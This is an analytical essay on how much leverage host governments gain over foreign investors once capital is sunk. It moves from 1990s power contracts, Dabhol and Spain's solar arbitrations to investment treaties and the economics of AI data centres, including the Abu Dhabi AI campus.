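### Private power stations in the 1990s

A power station is much harder to abandon than a computer-leasing business. In the 1990s many developing countries invited private companies to build power stations and sell the electricity to a state utility under a long contract. The contract usually had a take-or-pay clause, which obliged the utility to pay even if it did not need the power. Woodhouse (2005) explains in *The Experience with Independent Power Projects in Developing Countries* that investors tried to pass every country-related risk to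 the host government. They also borrowed as much as the banks would lend, partly because they believed governments would rather upset shareholders than large banks.

The value of new deals fell from almost $14 billion in 1998 to $3 billion in 1999. The Asian financial crisis had begun in 1997, and many of the governments that had signed contracts were reopening them. The table gives Woodhouse's account, including his ratings of each country as a place for private power investors.

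| Country | What happened to the contracts | How investors fared |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | The government kept to the original terms | Well, though payments were becoming a burden on the national budget |
| Philippines | The government renegotiated 29 of 35 | Well; investors still rated the country highly |
| Thailand | The government renegotiated most of them after the currency fell | Well; the state took over some of their currency losses |
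| China | Local officials reviewed prices every year and could leave plants idle | Badly |
| Indonesia | The government cancelled several | Badly |
| Argentina | The government converted payments from dollars to pesos in 2002 | Badly |

Woodhouse argues that many of these changes were not the obsolescing bargain that Vernon had in mind. A mining company bears the loss if the market for its copper collapses, whereas under a take-or-pay contract the state bears it. If a utility owes 5 US cents for each unit of electricity and the national currency loses half its value, the utility needs twice as much local money for each unit, while its customers are poorer and use less. A government in that position may ask for lower prices because it cannot pay, but its request will look just like an attempt to exploit a company that cannot leave.

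Investors sometimes asked for new terms themselves. The Thai contracts left them with the currency risk, which would have ruined the project companies if the government had insisted on the original terms. In a wider study of private infrastructure contracts by GI Hub, an infrastructure body founded by the G20 countries, renegotiation raised the price that the project could charge in 13 cases and lowered it in 10. So the number of renegotiations, like the number of expropriations, is a poor measure of how often hosts use their leverage.

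The power cases show that a host can win large concessions without driving investors away. The Philippines honoured its contracts throughout the Asian crisis, even paying for some plants that produced no electricity. It then reviewed all the contracts together and asked for concessions, citing serious trouble in its finances. The Argentine government, by contrast, waited months before announcing a policy and then imposed one. Woodhouse (2006), in *IPP Study Case Selection and Project Outcomes*, counts almost thirty arbitration claims against Argentina from investors in all industries. The power stations in both countries could not be moved, so the way each government handled the talks may explain part of the difference, though Argentina's crisis was also more severe.

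Governments could also end a dispute by buying out the investor. Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, had guaranteed a minimum income to the owners of the Termoceará gas plant. The owners had planned the plant during an electricity shortage, but prices had collapsed by the time it opened in late 2002, so the guarantee was expensive. Petrobras went to court to suspend the payments, lost, and bought the plant in 2005 for $137 million. The plant had cost about $100 million to build, so the investors probably made a modest profit.

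### Dabhol

The investors in the Dabhol power station, on the Indian coast south of Mumbai, had most of the protections then available. Enron, an American energy company, owned 80 per cent of the project. General Electric and Bechtel, which supplied equipment and construction, owned 10 per cent each. In 1993 their company signed a 20-year contract with the electricity board of the state of Maharashtra. The board promised to pay for the plant's capacity whether or not it used the power, and the price would rise if the rupee fell or fuel became more expensive. The state government guaranteed the payments, and the national government backed part of that guarantee. Disputes would go to arbitration in London.

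A coalition that had campaigned against the project won the state election of March 1995 and cancelled the contract in August. By then the companies had spent roughly a tenth of the total cost. They began arbitration but also negotiated, and within months agreed to a lower price and a somewhat larger plant.

The first part of the station opened in 1999. Fuel prices then rose and the rupee weakened, so the board bought as little from Dabhol as it could. This made each unit look even more expensive, because the fixed charge was spread over fewer units. The board fell behind on its payments in late 2000 and cancelled the contract in May 2001. Production stopped when the second, larger part of the station was almost complete.

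The guarantees proved worth little because the governments that gave them did not want to pay. Woodhouse lists the state's refusal to honour its guarantee among the broken commitments of the period. Arbitration in London stalled when Maharashtra's electricity regulator claimed jurisdiction over the dispute and Indian courts issued orders supporting it. The heavy borrowing did not deter the state either, even though Indian banks had lent much of the money.

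Two other protections worked better. An American government agency had insured part of the investment against political risk, and it paid out. General Electric and Bechtel had also invested through companies in Mauritius, which, unlike the United States, had an investment treaty with India. They brought claims under that treaty, and in 2005, four years after Enron went bankrupt, India's side settled for about $145 million with General Electric and $160 million with Bechtel.

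Maharashtra escaped a contract it could not afford, but it gained little from the plant, which stood idle for about five years. A state-owned company restarted it in 2006 and then struggled to find enough gas. The state electricity board had leverage mainly because it was the plant's only customer and could hurt the company by not paying. Few governments have that power over a data centre, which usually sells computing to private tenants, many of them abroad. A host government would have to use its control over permits, electricity or the law.

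### Home governments and continuing bargains

Dabhol's Mauritian companies could bring claims because two governments had signed a treaty before the dispute began. Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing ‘Bargaining Model’?*, makes such agreements central to a two-tier model of bargaining. In tier 1, home and host governments negotiate general rules on foreign investment, either directly or through international institutions. In tier 2, the company and the host negotiate over a particular project, as in Vernon's account, but the rules from tier 1 limit what the host can demand. He also argues that the extent of liberalisation differs predictably between industries and between pairs of countries. An American and a Chinese company with identical sites in one country could therefore face different risks.

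Home governments may also intervene in a dispute over a single policy. In 1980 Canada introduced the National Energy Program to raise its oil revenue and increase Canadian ownership of the industry. Foreign oil companies moved drilling rigs out of the country, cancelled new investments and asked the US government for help. A study by Barbara Jenkins, cited by Eden and colleagues, found that the companies defeated the programme, even though they could not move their existing wells.

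In Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal's model, a few poor countries may give up their leverage by signing a treaty, to draw investment away from their rivals. This pushes the rivals to sign too. Once all of them have signed, none has an advantage, and all are worse off than if none had signed.

Eden and colleagues propose replacing the single obsolescing bargain with a political bargaining model, in which companies and governments negotiate repeatedly over particular policies, often for a whole industry at once. Their aims may overlap, and domestic firms, unions and campaign groups also take part. Earlier promises limit both sides, since a government that has given one company special treatment may find it hard to offer something different to the next. In the Canadian car industry, for instance, the arrival of Asian manufacturers disrupted the arrangements the big three American carmakers had already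 reached with the government.

In the political bargaining model, the obsolescing bargain is a special case, which Eden and colleagues consider useful but rare. The newer model probably describes data centres better, because their owners will deal with the same government over electricity, tax, planning and security for years. It is also harder to test, because Vernon predicted which side would gain strength, while the newer model allows either side to gain it, depending on a long list of resources and constraints.

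### Spain's solar plants

*Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain*, a commentary on investment contracts, argues that because of treaties, governments can no longer easily renegotiate with unwilling investors. Spain's treatment of its solar plants is a good test of that claim, because Spain is a rich democracy with independent courts and had signed a strong treaty.

In May 2007, Spain issued a decree offering solar panel owners up to about 44 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, around ten times the wholesale price, for 25 years, and a lower rate after that. The decree exempted plants already in operation from later revisions of the rates. The government had planned for about 400 megawatts of panels by 2010, but investors installed well over 2,000 megawatts in 2008 alone. The government did not raise electricity bills enough to cover its commitments, and by 2013 the electricity system owed more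 than €25 billion.

The government reduced the payments in stages:

- In 2010 it limited the number of hours each year for which existing solar panels could earn the special price, and the number of years for which they could receive it.
- From 2013 it taxed the revenue of all electricity producers at 7 per cent.
- In July 2013 it abolished the special prices. Rules issued in 2014 gave each plant enough to earn a "reasonable return", at first about 7.4 per cent before tax, over its whole life. Officials based this on the costs of a standard plant and counted what owners had already earned.

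A hypothetical solar farm shows why owners kept producing. It costs 100 to build and earns 12 a year for 25 years, with running costs of 2 a year, which gives the owner a return of almost 9 per cent a year. If the government cuts the income to 8, the return falls to about 3.4 per cent. But the farm still earns 6 a year more than it costs to run, and used panels sell for little. Spain also had more generating capacity than it needed at the time, so the threat of losing new investment was weak.

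Foreign investors filed about 50 cases against Spain under the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that lets energy investors from one member country bring claims against another. They mainly argued that Spain had denied them "fair and equitable treatment", because it had persuaded them to build by promising stable payments. Some also claimed expropriation, but this was harder to prove because they still owned working plants. The results varied widely, as these five cases show.

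| Claimant | Year | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Charanne, which challenged only the 2010 cuts | 2016 | Nothing |
| Eiser | 2017 | €128 million, annulled in 2020 because an arbitrator had not disclosed his links with an expert witness |
| Masdar, an Abu Dhabi state company, through a Dutch subsidiary | 2018 | €64.5 million |
| NextEra, an American company, through Dutch subsidiaries | 2019 | About €290 million |
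| Stadtwerke München, a German city utility | 2019 | Nothing |

The Charanne tribunal saw the 2007 decree as a general law that Spain could adjust within reason, not as a promise to particular investors. The Eiser tribunal agreed that governments may change their rules but found that Spain had replaced the entire system and destroyed almost all the value of the investment. Other tribunals disagreed about how much weight to give the decree's statement on existing plants. Some awarded compensation only where the new payments fell short of a reasonable return.

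Winning an award has rarely led to payment. The awards against Spain total well over €1 billion before interest, but by 2025 Spain had paid almost nothing voluntarily. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2021 that the treaty's arbitration clause does not apply to disputes between an EU member and an investor from another member. In March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying one award of about €101 million would be illegal state aid. Creditors have asked courts in other countries to enforce the awards, and Australia's High Court ruled in 2023 that Spain could not use state immunity to stop a court from recognising an award. The holders of an award made to JGC, a Japanese engineering company, reported in 2025 that they had recovered roughly €30 million by claiming money owed to Spain in Belgium.

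Spain obtained new terms, and the treaty has cost it little so far compared with what it saved. The government expected the July 2013 measures to take about €2.7 billion a year from electricity companies of all kinds. Tens of thousands of small Spanish owners also lost income but could not use the treaty against their own government. But very few companies built new renewable plants in Spain for several years afterwards. In 2019 the government offered to keep the 7.4 per cent return for existing plants until 2031 if their owners gave up any arbitration claims. The offer fits Eden and colleagues' account of repeated bargaining and suggests that the unpaid claims still gave investors some leverage.

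### What treaties allow a host to change

An investment treaty rarely prevents a government from passing a new rule, but the government may have to compensate the investor if it does. If a government expects to gain 60 from a demand and sees an even chance of having to pay 50 in compensation, its expected gain falls to 35. The deterrent depends on how likely the investor is to win and then to collect.

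A stabilisation clause increases the investor's chance of winning a claim against the host, because it is a specific promise to one company. How much it limits the host depends on which legal changes it covers. If the clause in a data-centre agreement froze only the tax rate, the host could still introduce inspections or require staff vetting, but if the clause covered any legal change that raised the operator's costs, the host might have to pay for them. *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* advises governments to provide for future events in the first contract. A host that may want security terms later would therefore need to exempt them from the stabilisation clause at the start, when the company can still go elsewhere.

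Without such a promise, governments have considerable freedom to regulate. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a dispute over a fuel additive, the tribunal held that a non-discriminatory rule for a public purpose, adopted by due process, is not normally expropriation unless the government had specifically committed to the investor not to adopt it. Uruguay won on similar grounds in 2016 against the tobacco company Philip Morris, which had challenged its requirement for large health warnings on cigarette packets. A rule that all large data centres, domestic and foreign, must guard their server halls and report attempted thefts would therefore be fairly safe from challenge. It would be easier to challenge a rule that affected only one American operator and came soon after a tax dispute, even if ministers called it a security measure.

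Many treaties also contain an exception for essential security. The stronger versions let a government take any measure it considers necessary, so a tribunal can review little beyond good faith. Under the weaker versions, the tribunal decides whether the exception applies. India relied on weaker clauses after it cancelled a satellite contract with the company Devas in 2011, partly to keep the radio frequencies for its armed forces. One tribunal accepted the security argument for 60 per cent of the frequencies and found India liable for the rest. Another tribunal, hearing Deutsche Telekom's claim under a different treaty, rejected the argument entirely.

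The exception would probably cover rules to stop a foreign state from stealing AI models or sabotaging a site. It is less likely to cover safety terms about a model's effects on consumers or jobs. For those, the host would have to rely on its ordinary freedom to regulate.

### American investors in four host countries

The United States has no agreement that lets an American company bring an investment claim against the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its agreements with two of the four protect investments, but the company would need the US government to bring the case.

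| Host | Agreement with the United States | Treaty claims an American company might make through a subsidiary elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No investment treaty or free trade agreement | Possible under British treaties with, for example, Hong Kong and Singapore |
| Ireland | Treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation (1950); disputes go to the International Court of Justice | Very limited, because Ireland has no bilateral investment treaties in force |
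| Australia | Free trade agreement (2005) with an investment chapter but no company claims | Possible under Australian agreements with, for example, Hong Kong and Singapore |
| UAE | No investment treaty or free trade agreement | Possible under UAE treaties with, for example, the United Kingdom |

Claims by governments are slow, and the investor's home government must think the case worth the trouble. In 1968 the mayor of Palermo, in Sicily, requisitioned an electronics factory that its American owner, Raytheon, was about to close. The United States took Italy to the International Court of Justice under a treaty of the same kind as Ireland's and lost in 1989, 21 years after the requisition. The agreement with Australia also has one of the stronger security exceptions, so it would do little to stop Australia from adopting security terms for data centres.

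World Trade Organization rules limit host governments a little further. Eden and colleagues note that its agreement on services obliges governments to treat suppliers from all member countries alike, but does not generally require them to treat foreign suppliers as well as domestic ones. Governments have to list the services they agree to open. Disputes under these rules are also between governments.

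An American company can try to get better legal protection by owning the site through a subsidiary in a country with a better treaty, as NextEra did with a Dutch subsidiary, but it has to do this early. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary when Australia was already planning to require plain cigarette packets, and in 2015 a tribunal threw out its claim against Australia as an abuse of process. Some agreements also let a host refuse protection to a shell company with no real business in the country where it is registered.

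For most American owners, the law of the host country is likely to matter more than any treaty. The constitutions of Ireland and Australia protect property, and the European Convention on Human Rights does so in Ireland and the United Kingdom. In the UAE, an investor would depend more on the contract, especially on where disputes will be heard and whether the state has agreed to let creditors seize its assets. The site owner, operator and tenant may come from different countries and hold different contracts, so a new rule could give only one of them a claim for compensation.

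## What is sunk in a 100-megawatt AI data centre

How much a host government can ask of a data centre's owner depends on what the owner would lose by leaving. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) provides figures for estimating that loss. Its financial model, built for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, covers a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. A site of that size is large, although the biggest clusters already use about ten times as much power. The paper argues that governments can more easily regulate a company that has sunk capital in their country, but its model compares countries before a company has chosen one, so measuring the host's later leverage requires some further calculation.

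### The Carnegie model

The model's main assumptions are that a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Google or Amazon) builds the site on new land and pays for it from its own cash.

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia GB200, in racks of 72 |
| Period | 12 years, with a 12-month build-up to full capacity |
| Price of an hour on one chip | $10 at first, falling as newer chips appear |
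| Share of chip time in use | 70 per cent |
| Hardware refresh | Every 4 years, with similar profits from each new set of chips |
| Discount rate | About 6 per cent a year after inflation |
| Value of the site after 12 years | 8 times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation |
| Power | The average of two cases: gas generators until the grid connection is ready, and waiting for the grid |

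The estimated life-cycle value of an American site is roughly $10 billion, which is the present value of all the project's future cash flows after costs and tax. The paper cautions that this total is sensitive to the value it assigns the site after year 12. That value may be too high because it is based on earnings before depreciation, which leave out the cost of replacing the chips.

A new site running at full capacity takes in nearly $200 million a month. At $10 an hour and 70 per cent use, one chip earns about $5,100 a month, so the site would need slightly under 40,000 chips to earn that much. Revenue then falls as better chips come onto the market. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that it could be down to tens of millions a month by the time the owner replaces the chips.

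Most of the money goes on equipment that the owner could, in principle, remove. Bank of America puts information technology (IT) equipment, mainly chips and servers, at about 80 per cent of capital cost. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or 68 per cent, is IT hardware. For 100 megawatts, that means about $3 billion of hardware and $1.4 billion of everything else. Land is about 1 per cent of the cost.

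At these prices, the site's revenue would match its construction cost in about two years, before running expenses. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates a payback of around one year, with a considerable margin of error. Few mines pay for themselves so quickly. A fast payback makes a company more willing to build where it expects the government to ask for more, because one or two good years may cover its costs. It does not reduce what the government can ask for later, since a company deciding whether to stay considers only future earnings.

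### How the refresh changes the bargain

Suppose an owner spends 100 units, 80 on IT equipment and 20 on buildings and power supply. It writes off the equipment evenly over four years and the rest over 15. The table shows the value left in its accounts.

| Years since opening | IT equipment | Buildings and power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 18.7 | 78.7 |
| 2 | 40 | 17.3 | 57.3 |
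| 3 | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| 4, before the refresh | 0 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| 4, after the refresh | 80 | 14.7 | 94.7 |
| 7 | 20 | 10.7 | 30.7 |
| 8, before the refresh | 0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

Just before the refresh, the company has about 15 units at stake and must decide where to spend another 80. It can spend them in another country, so this is its chance to refuse terms it dislikes or to ask for something in return. Once the new chips are running, almost 95 units are at stake and the host is in the stronger position again.

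The owner of a mine rarely gets such a chance, because the shafts and smelters stay useful for as long as there is ore. Chile had to court its copper companies again in 1955, but that happened once in a generation. The owner of a data centre decides every few years whether to reinvest, and if it decides not to, most of the revenue soon disappears.

As in Thomas and Worrall's model, the prospect of later investment gives the host government a reason to limit its demands. For an AI data centre, the next investment is never more than about four years away and is nearly as large as the first. A minister who expects to leave office in two years may still prefer to demand more right after a hardware refresh.

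The equipment's value swings less if the owner replaces the chips in batches. With four equal batches of 20 units, one bought each year, it moves between 30 and 50 instead of between 0 and 80. The company always has something to lose, but it can also withhold a new instalment every year, like the firms that built their plants in stages to keep governments cooperative. The value left also depends on the split between equipment and buildings. With Epoch AI's figure of 68 per cent for hardware, about 23 units would remain just before the first refresh.

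Only part of this investment is sunk, because the owner can sell or move some of the equipment. If a company could sell the chips, valued at 60 units, for 45 after one year, only 15 would be sunk. Some of what the other 20 units paid for can also be moved. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports estimates by the research firm Bernstein that put generators and turbines at about 6 per cent of capital cost, transformers at 5, backup power units at 4 and cooling at 4. Generators are in short supply, so the owner should be able to sell them. Large transformers are harder to sell because manufacturers make them to order, and the grid connection has to stay where it is.

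### How long chips last and what they fetch

The four-year refresh is an assumption, and operators use different figures. According to ARPU, a technology newsletter, Amazon cut the accounting life of some servers and network equipment from six years to five in 2025, and had retired other equipment early at a cost of about $920 million. Scaleway, a French cloud company, assumed three years. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, use chips intensively for five or six years and then keep them in lighter use for several more. The study assumes that the cooling system lasts 20 years and the power equipment 25.

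A data centre's annual cost depends heavily on how long its IT equipment lasts. In a model by Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt site costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Resale prices suggest that old chips lose most of their value, but more slowly than a four-year write-off implies. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running AI models on second-hand chips, collected prices from eBay. By March 2026 Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, sold for $1,900, 84 per cent below its launch price. The V100, released in 2018, sold for $60, a fall of more than 99 per cent. An owner who had written off an A100 over four years could therefore still have sold it, though anyone selling 40,000 chips at once would probably have had to accept a lower price.

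Rents on older chips have risen, although until late 2025 most people in the industry expected them to fall as new chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis sells market research and helps to arrange rentals, so it is not disinterested, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* also reports an increase. It cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that put H100 rents up 35 per cent between January and October 2026, and rents on the older A100 slightly up.

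*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian article based on the same price series, reports that H100 rents fell to about 23 per cent below their January level before rising. SemiAnalysis found that one-year contracts became more expensive in the same quarter, so short-term and contract prices can evidently move in opposite directions for months.

A longer chip life has two opposite effects on the host's leverage. The company replaces its chips less often, so it has fewer natural occasions to leave and more earnings at risk between them. But chips that stay valuable are also worth more to a buyer or at another of the company's sites, so the company loses less by leaving. The host's leverage over the chips comes only from the cost of moving them and the time they stand idle.

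### A delayed opening and a forced stop

A government can interrupt a project before it opens, for example by withholding a permit, or order a finished site to stop. In the model, opening an American site three months late costs $178 million, and opening it a year late costs $543 million. A new site running at full capacity would lose nearly $600 million in revenue if it were stopped for three months, which is three times the monthly figure. The first two amounts are costs of delay and the third is lost revenue, so comparing them does not show that the host's leverage more than triples when the site opens.

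The cost of a delay comes mainly from waiting. The company still gets its years of operation, but later, and it also pays for most of the chips later because they usually arrive at the end of construction. At a 6 per cent discount rate, $10 billion of value that arrives a year late is worth about $9.43 billion today, a loss of roughly $570 million, which is close to the model's own figure. In a three-month suspension, the company has already bought the chips, and it permanently loses three months of their use because they become outdated at the same pace whether or not they are running.

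The $600 million, however, is gross revenue. An idle site uses much less electricity, and lower profits mean less tax. Electricity accounts for under 5 per cent of revenue in the model. If the company saves $30 million on electricity and would have paid a quarter of the remaining $570 million in tax, the suspension costs it about $430 million, which is still 2.4 times the cost of the delay. Refunds to customers would add to the loss, while customers willing to wait would reduce it.

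When the chips are old, a suspension can instead cost the company less than a delay of the same length. If revenue has fallen to $50 million a month shortly before a refresh, a three-month suspension forgoes $150 million, which is less than the modelled cost of a three-month delay. By threatening to close the site at that point, the host threatens the company with a much smaller loss than it could have three years earlier.

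These figures depend on the assumed price of $10 an hour. Phillips-Robins and colleagues took it from public price lists, where the cheapest GB200 cost $10.50 in May 2026, and adjusted it for discounts and differences between sellers. Prices for the B200, a closely related chip, show how uncertain it is. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reported a rise from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 about six weeks later. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) estimated the price at $9.52 by 28 November. At $5 an hour, the amount forgone during the three-month suspension would be about $300 million instead of $600 million.

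Advertised prices also tend to be higher than what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that figure with a typical advertised rate of $3.53, a gap of 22 per cent. If the GB200 earned 22 per cent less than the model assumes, the revenue lost in the suspension would fall to about $465 million. The life-cycle value would fall by a larger percentage, because most costs would stay the same. In the model, 5 per cent more revenue adds about 8.5 per cent to the value. If the same ratio holds for a fall, the site would be worth a little over $6 billion, and a three-month delay would cost roughly $110 million. A lower price therefore weakens both of the host's threats, especially the threat of delay.

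### What the company can move

A company that has to stop work at one site may be able to continue elsewhere, because models and data can be sent over a network. Distance from users matters little for training, which uses huge amounts of computing to create a model. Running a finished model often requires a site near its users so that it can respond quickly, as Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) explains in *Financing the AI Buildout*.

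Work moved out of a data centre still needs chips at another site. If a company had ten equal sites, each running at 90 per cent of capacity, and a government closed one, the other nine would have just enough spare capacity to take over its work. If the sites were running at 99 per cent, the remaining nine could absorb only about a tenth of it. A company with a single site could absorb none, and would be as exposed as Occidental was in Libya.

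In early 2026 the industry had little spare capacity. SemiAnalysis found that short-term rentals had sold out for every type of chip, and that customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When it asked providers for only 64 older chips, half had none left. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised several prices by 17 to 21 per cent from October, so the shortage had probably not ended by then.

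When every site is full, work moved from a closed site displaces other work. A large company would give up its least valuable computing, wherever it was running. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses this reasoning to value idle chips at their rental price, since a company that can either use an hour of computing or rent it out should treat the rent as the value of its least valuable hour. Moving work therefore protects a company's most important customers but does little to reduce the total loss while capacity is short.

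The company could move or sell the chips, but most existing halls could not take them without expensive work. A rack of recent chips can need more than 100 kilowatts and liquid cooling, while racks in older data centres used 5 to 10 kilowatts and air cooling. American export licences may also limit where the chips can go, and a host government in a serious dispute could stop them at the border.

On-site power reduces the host's leverage over electricity supply, because a data centre with its own gas generators can keep running if the grid operator cuts it off. It can also open sooner. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume 18 months to first operation with on-site power and 30 months with a grid connection. A company that can build a replacement a year earlier has less to fear from losing its present site. But the host can still restrict the generators' fuel and permits.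 Generators also usually cost more to run than grid power, and most operators see them as temporary.

### How far construction shifts the bargain

The model gives rough numbers for Vernon's theory. Before construction, the differences between the countries an investor can choose from are small. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) ranks first of the ten, with a life-cycle value only 3.5 per cent above that of the United States. An investor would give up at most about $350 million to build in the UAE before preferring the American site.

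Suppose the investor builds in the UAE, and the government makes new demands soon after the opening. If we use American costs for simplicity, the investor would lose $1.4 billion in buildings and power supply if it left and could not sell them. A replacement site in the United States would take about two years to open, and that delay would cost another $1.1 billion at the model's discount rate. Leaving would therefore cost $2.5 billion if the investor could recover all of the $3 billion it spent on IT equipment, and $4 billion if it could recover only half. The most the host could demand has risen roughly seven- to elevenfold from $350 million.

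These numbers are very approximate, and the investor can lower them considerably. If it has a suitable hall with power available elsewhere, it avoids the two-year wait. It can also time its departure to coincide with a chip refresh and start work on the replacement site two years beforehand. The old chips would then be worth little, and its main loss would be the remaining value of the buildings and power supply, about $1 billion. The refresh therefore restores much of the investor's original bargaining power, but not all of it.

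Scarce electricity makes leaving more expensive. *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be 38 gigawatts short of the power they need between 2026 and 2028, before counting emergency measures such as new gas turbines. In some regions, a grid connection already takes five to seven years. If the replacement took five years instead of two, the waiting cost in the example would rise from $1.1 billion to about $2.5 billion. A powered site is the closest thing a data-centre host has to a copper deposit, because the company cannot take it away and may struggle to find another.

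The estimate also assumes that the investor would build in only one of the two countries. If the investor has plenty of chips and money but too few powered sites, it would want to build in both, and a new American site would not make up for losing the one in the UAE. The host could then demand much more, even before construction. The shortage of sites also helps the investor, because another company might pay well for the site, though that company would offer less if the new rules applied to any owner.

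Local data rules can also tie work to a place. If a country requires its banks to keep customer records at home, an operator cannot serve them from abroad during a suspension and may lose them to a local competitor. A site with many such customers is worth more to its owner than its chips alone, but the host also has to be more careful with it, because a suspension would interrupt service to its own banks. A site that trains models for users worldwide has fewer local ties. The host could stop it with less harm to its own economy, but the company could also move the work more easily.

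### Who loses if the site stops

The Carnegie model assumes that one company pays for the site and collects the revenue. Several companies often share these roles, because even the largest technology firms rent many of their data centres. Six large companies have lease commitments of more than $1.2 trillion, according to a count cited by Lichtenberg.

Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana is the best-documented example of how such a deal divides risk. Meta owned the whole project before selling 80 per cent of it to Blue Owl, an investment firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, about nine-tenths of the project's roughly $30 billion cost. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the usual cost per megawatt at $11 million for buildings and about $2 million for power supply. At those rates, Hyperion's two gigawatts would cost $26 billion without chips, so the joint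 venture probably pays for the long-lived part of the site while Meta supplies the equipment inside.

Meta is the only tenant. It has signed up to five four-year leases, running from 2029 to 2049, and can give up part or all of the site whenever one of them ends. Each lease is as long as the refresh cycle in the Carnegie model, so Meta could leave at about the time its chips need replacing. If it left, the owners would put the site up for sale, and Meta would have to cover any shortfall below a minimum price fixed in the contract. Meta could therefore still lose money on the site after its chips are worn out. If the minimum were $20 billion, for example, and new government rules reduced the best offer to $14 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion for a site in which it holds a minority stake.

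If a government stopped the site mid-lease, the effect would depend on whether Meta still owed rent. If it did, Meta would be paying for buildings it could not use while its own chips aged inside them, and the lenders would be safe as long as it paid. If it did not, the joint venture would soon be in financial trouble. Interest on its debt, at 6.58 per cent, is about $440 million every three months, and only about $3 billion of the owners' money would absorb losses before the lenders had to.

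The table sets out the usual position of each party, though one company may fill several roles.

| Party | What it has at stake in the site | What it loses if the site stops |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Buildings and power supply, mostly bought with borrowed money | Rent, if the tenant can stop paying, and much of the resale value |
| Operator | The chips, if it owns them | Income from the chips while they become outdated |
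| Tenant | Advance payments, set-up work and any guarantees | Computing, and perhaps rent for a site it cannot use |
| Lender | Loans secured on the buildings, the chips or customers' contracts | Interest and then principal, once the owner's money runs out |

A host government's threat can therefore fall on parties that do not control the conduct the government wants to change. The owner of a building can put up fences and check visitors, but it cannot change how its tenant tests an AI model. The owner may also struggle to find another tenant. Owen (2026) warns in *Pop goes the compute?*, a lawyer's guide to data-centre contracts, that companies are building more single-tenant sites, and that the tenant may leave when the power and cooling no longer suit the latest chips.

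Lenders may press for a quick settlement, especially when their collateral is losing value. Nebius borrowed about $775 million in 2026 against installed chips and customers' payments, and both would be worth less after a long closure. But lenders do not always restrain a government, as the Dabhol dispute showed.

Frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models, are often several contracts away from the site. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not finance such large projects alone, so they get much of their computing through hyperscalers. SemiAnalysis describes a common arrangement in which a smaller cloud company owns the chips, a hyperscaler rents them on a four- or five-year contract, and a developer rents them from the hyperscaler. If a government closes the site, the cloud company has idle chips and the hyperscaler may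 still have to honour its contract. The developer needs computing elsewhere, but it can copy its models to another site.

The developer may still have some money sunk in the site. SemiAnalysis reports that in the 2026 shortage some smaller AI companies agreed to pay more than 20 per cent of a long contract in advance. On a $2 billion contract, that would be over $400 million, which the developer might not get back quickly if the site closed. The developer may also have spent months adapting its software to the chips and network.

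Otherwise, the developer mainly loses time. During a computing shortage, losing 100 megawatts could force the developer to delay a new model or turn away customers, and it might concede a lot to avoid that. But the host government's leverage would then come from the shortage, not from anything the developer has sunk in the country, and would shrink as soon as other sites had spare capacity.

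## The Abu Dhabi AI campus

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building one of the largest AI data-centre projects outside the United States. If completed as planned, the Abu Dhabi site will have 5 gigawatts of power, fifty times as much as the site in the Carnegie model. In Vernon's account, a foreign company pays for the mine and the host government risks little of its own money, but in Abu Dhabi companies close to the government own the buildings, so the host has sunk capital of its own to lose. The chips come from the United States, whose government can block further exports.

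### Stargate UAE

The US and Emirati governments announced the UAE–US AI Campus in May 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to the UAE. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster of AI chips. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and joined its board, according to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025).

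| Role | Who fills it at Stargate UAE |
|---|---|
| Site owner | Khazna Data Centers, a subsidiary of G42, which is also leading construction |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle, under the plan the partners announced in 2025 |
| Tenant | OpenAI and other American companies, with some capacity for Emirati agencies and businesses |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia |
| Chip owner | Not fully public |

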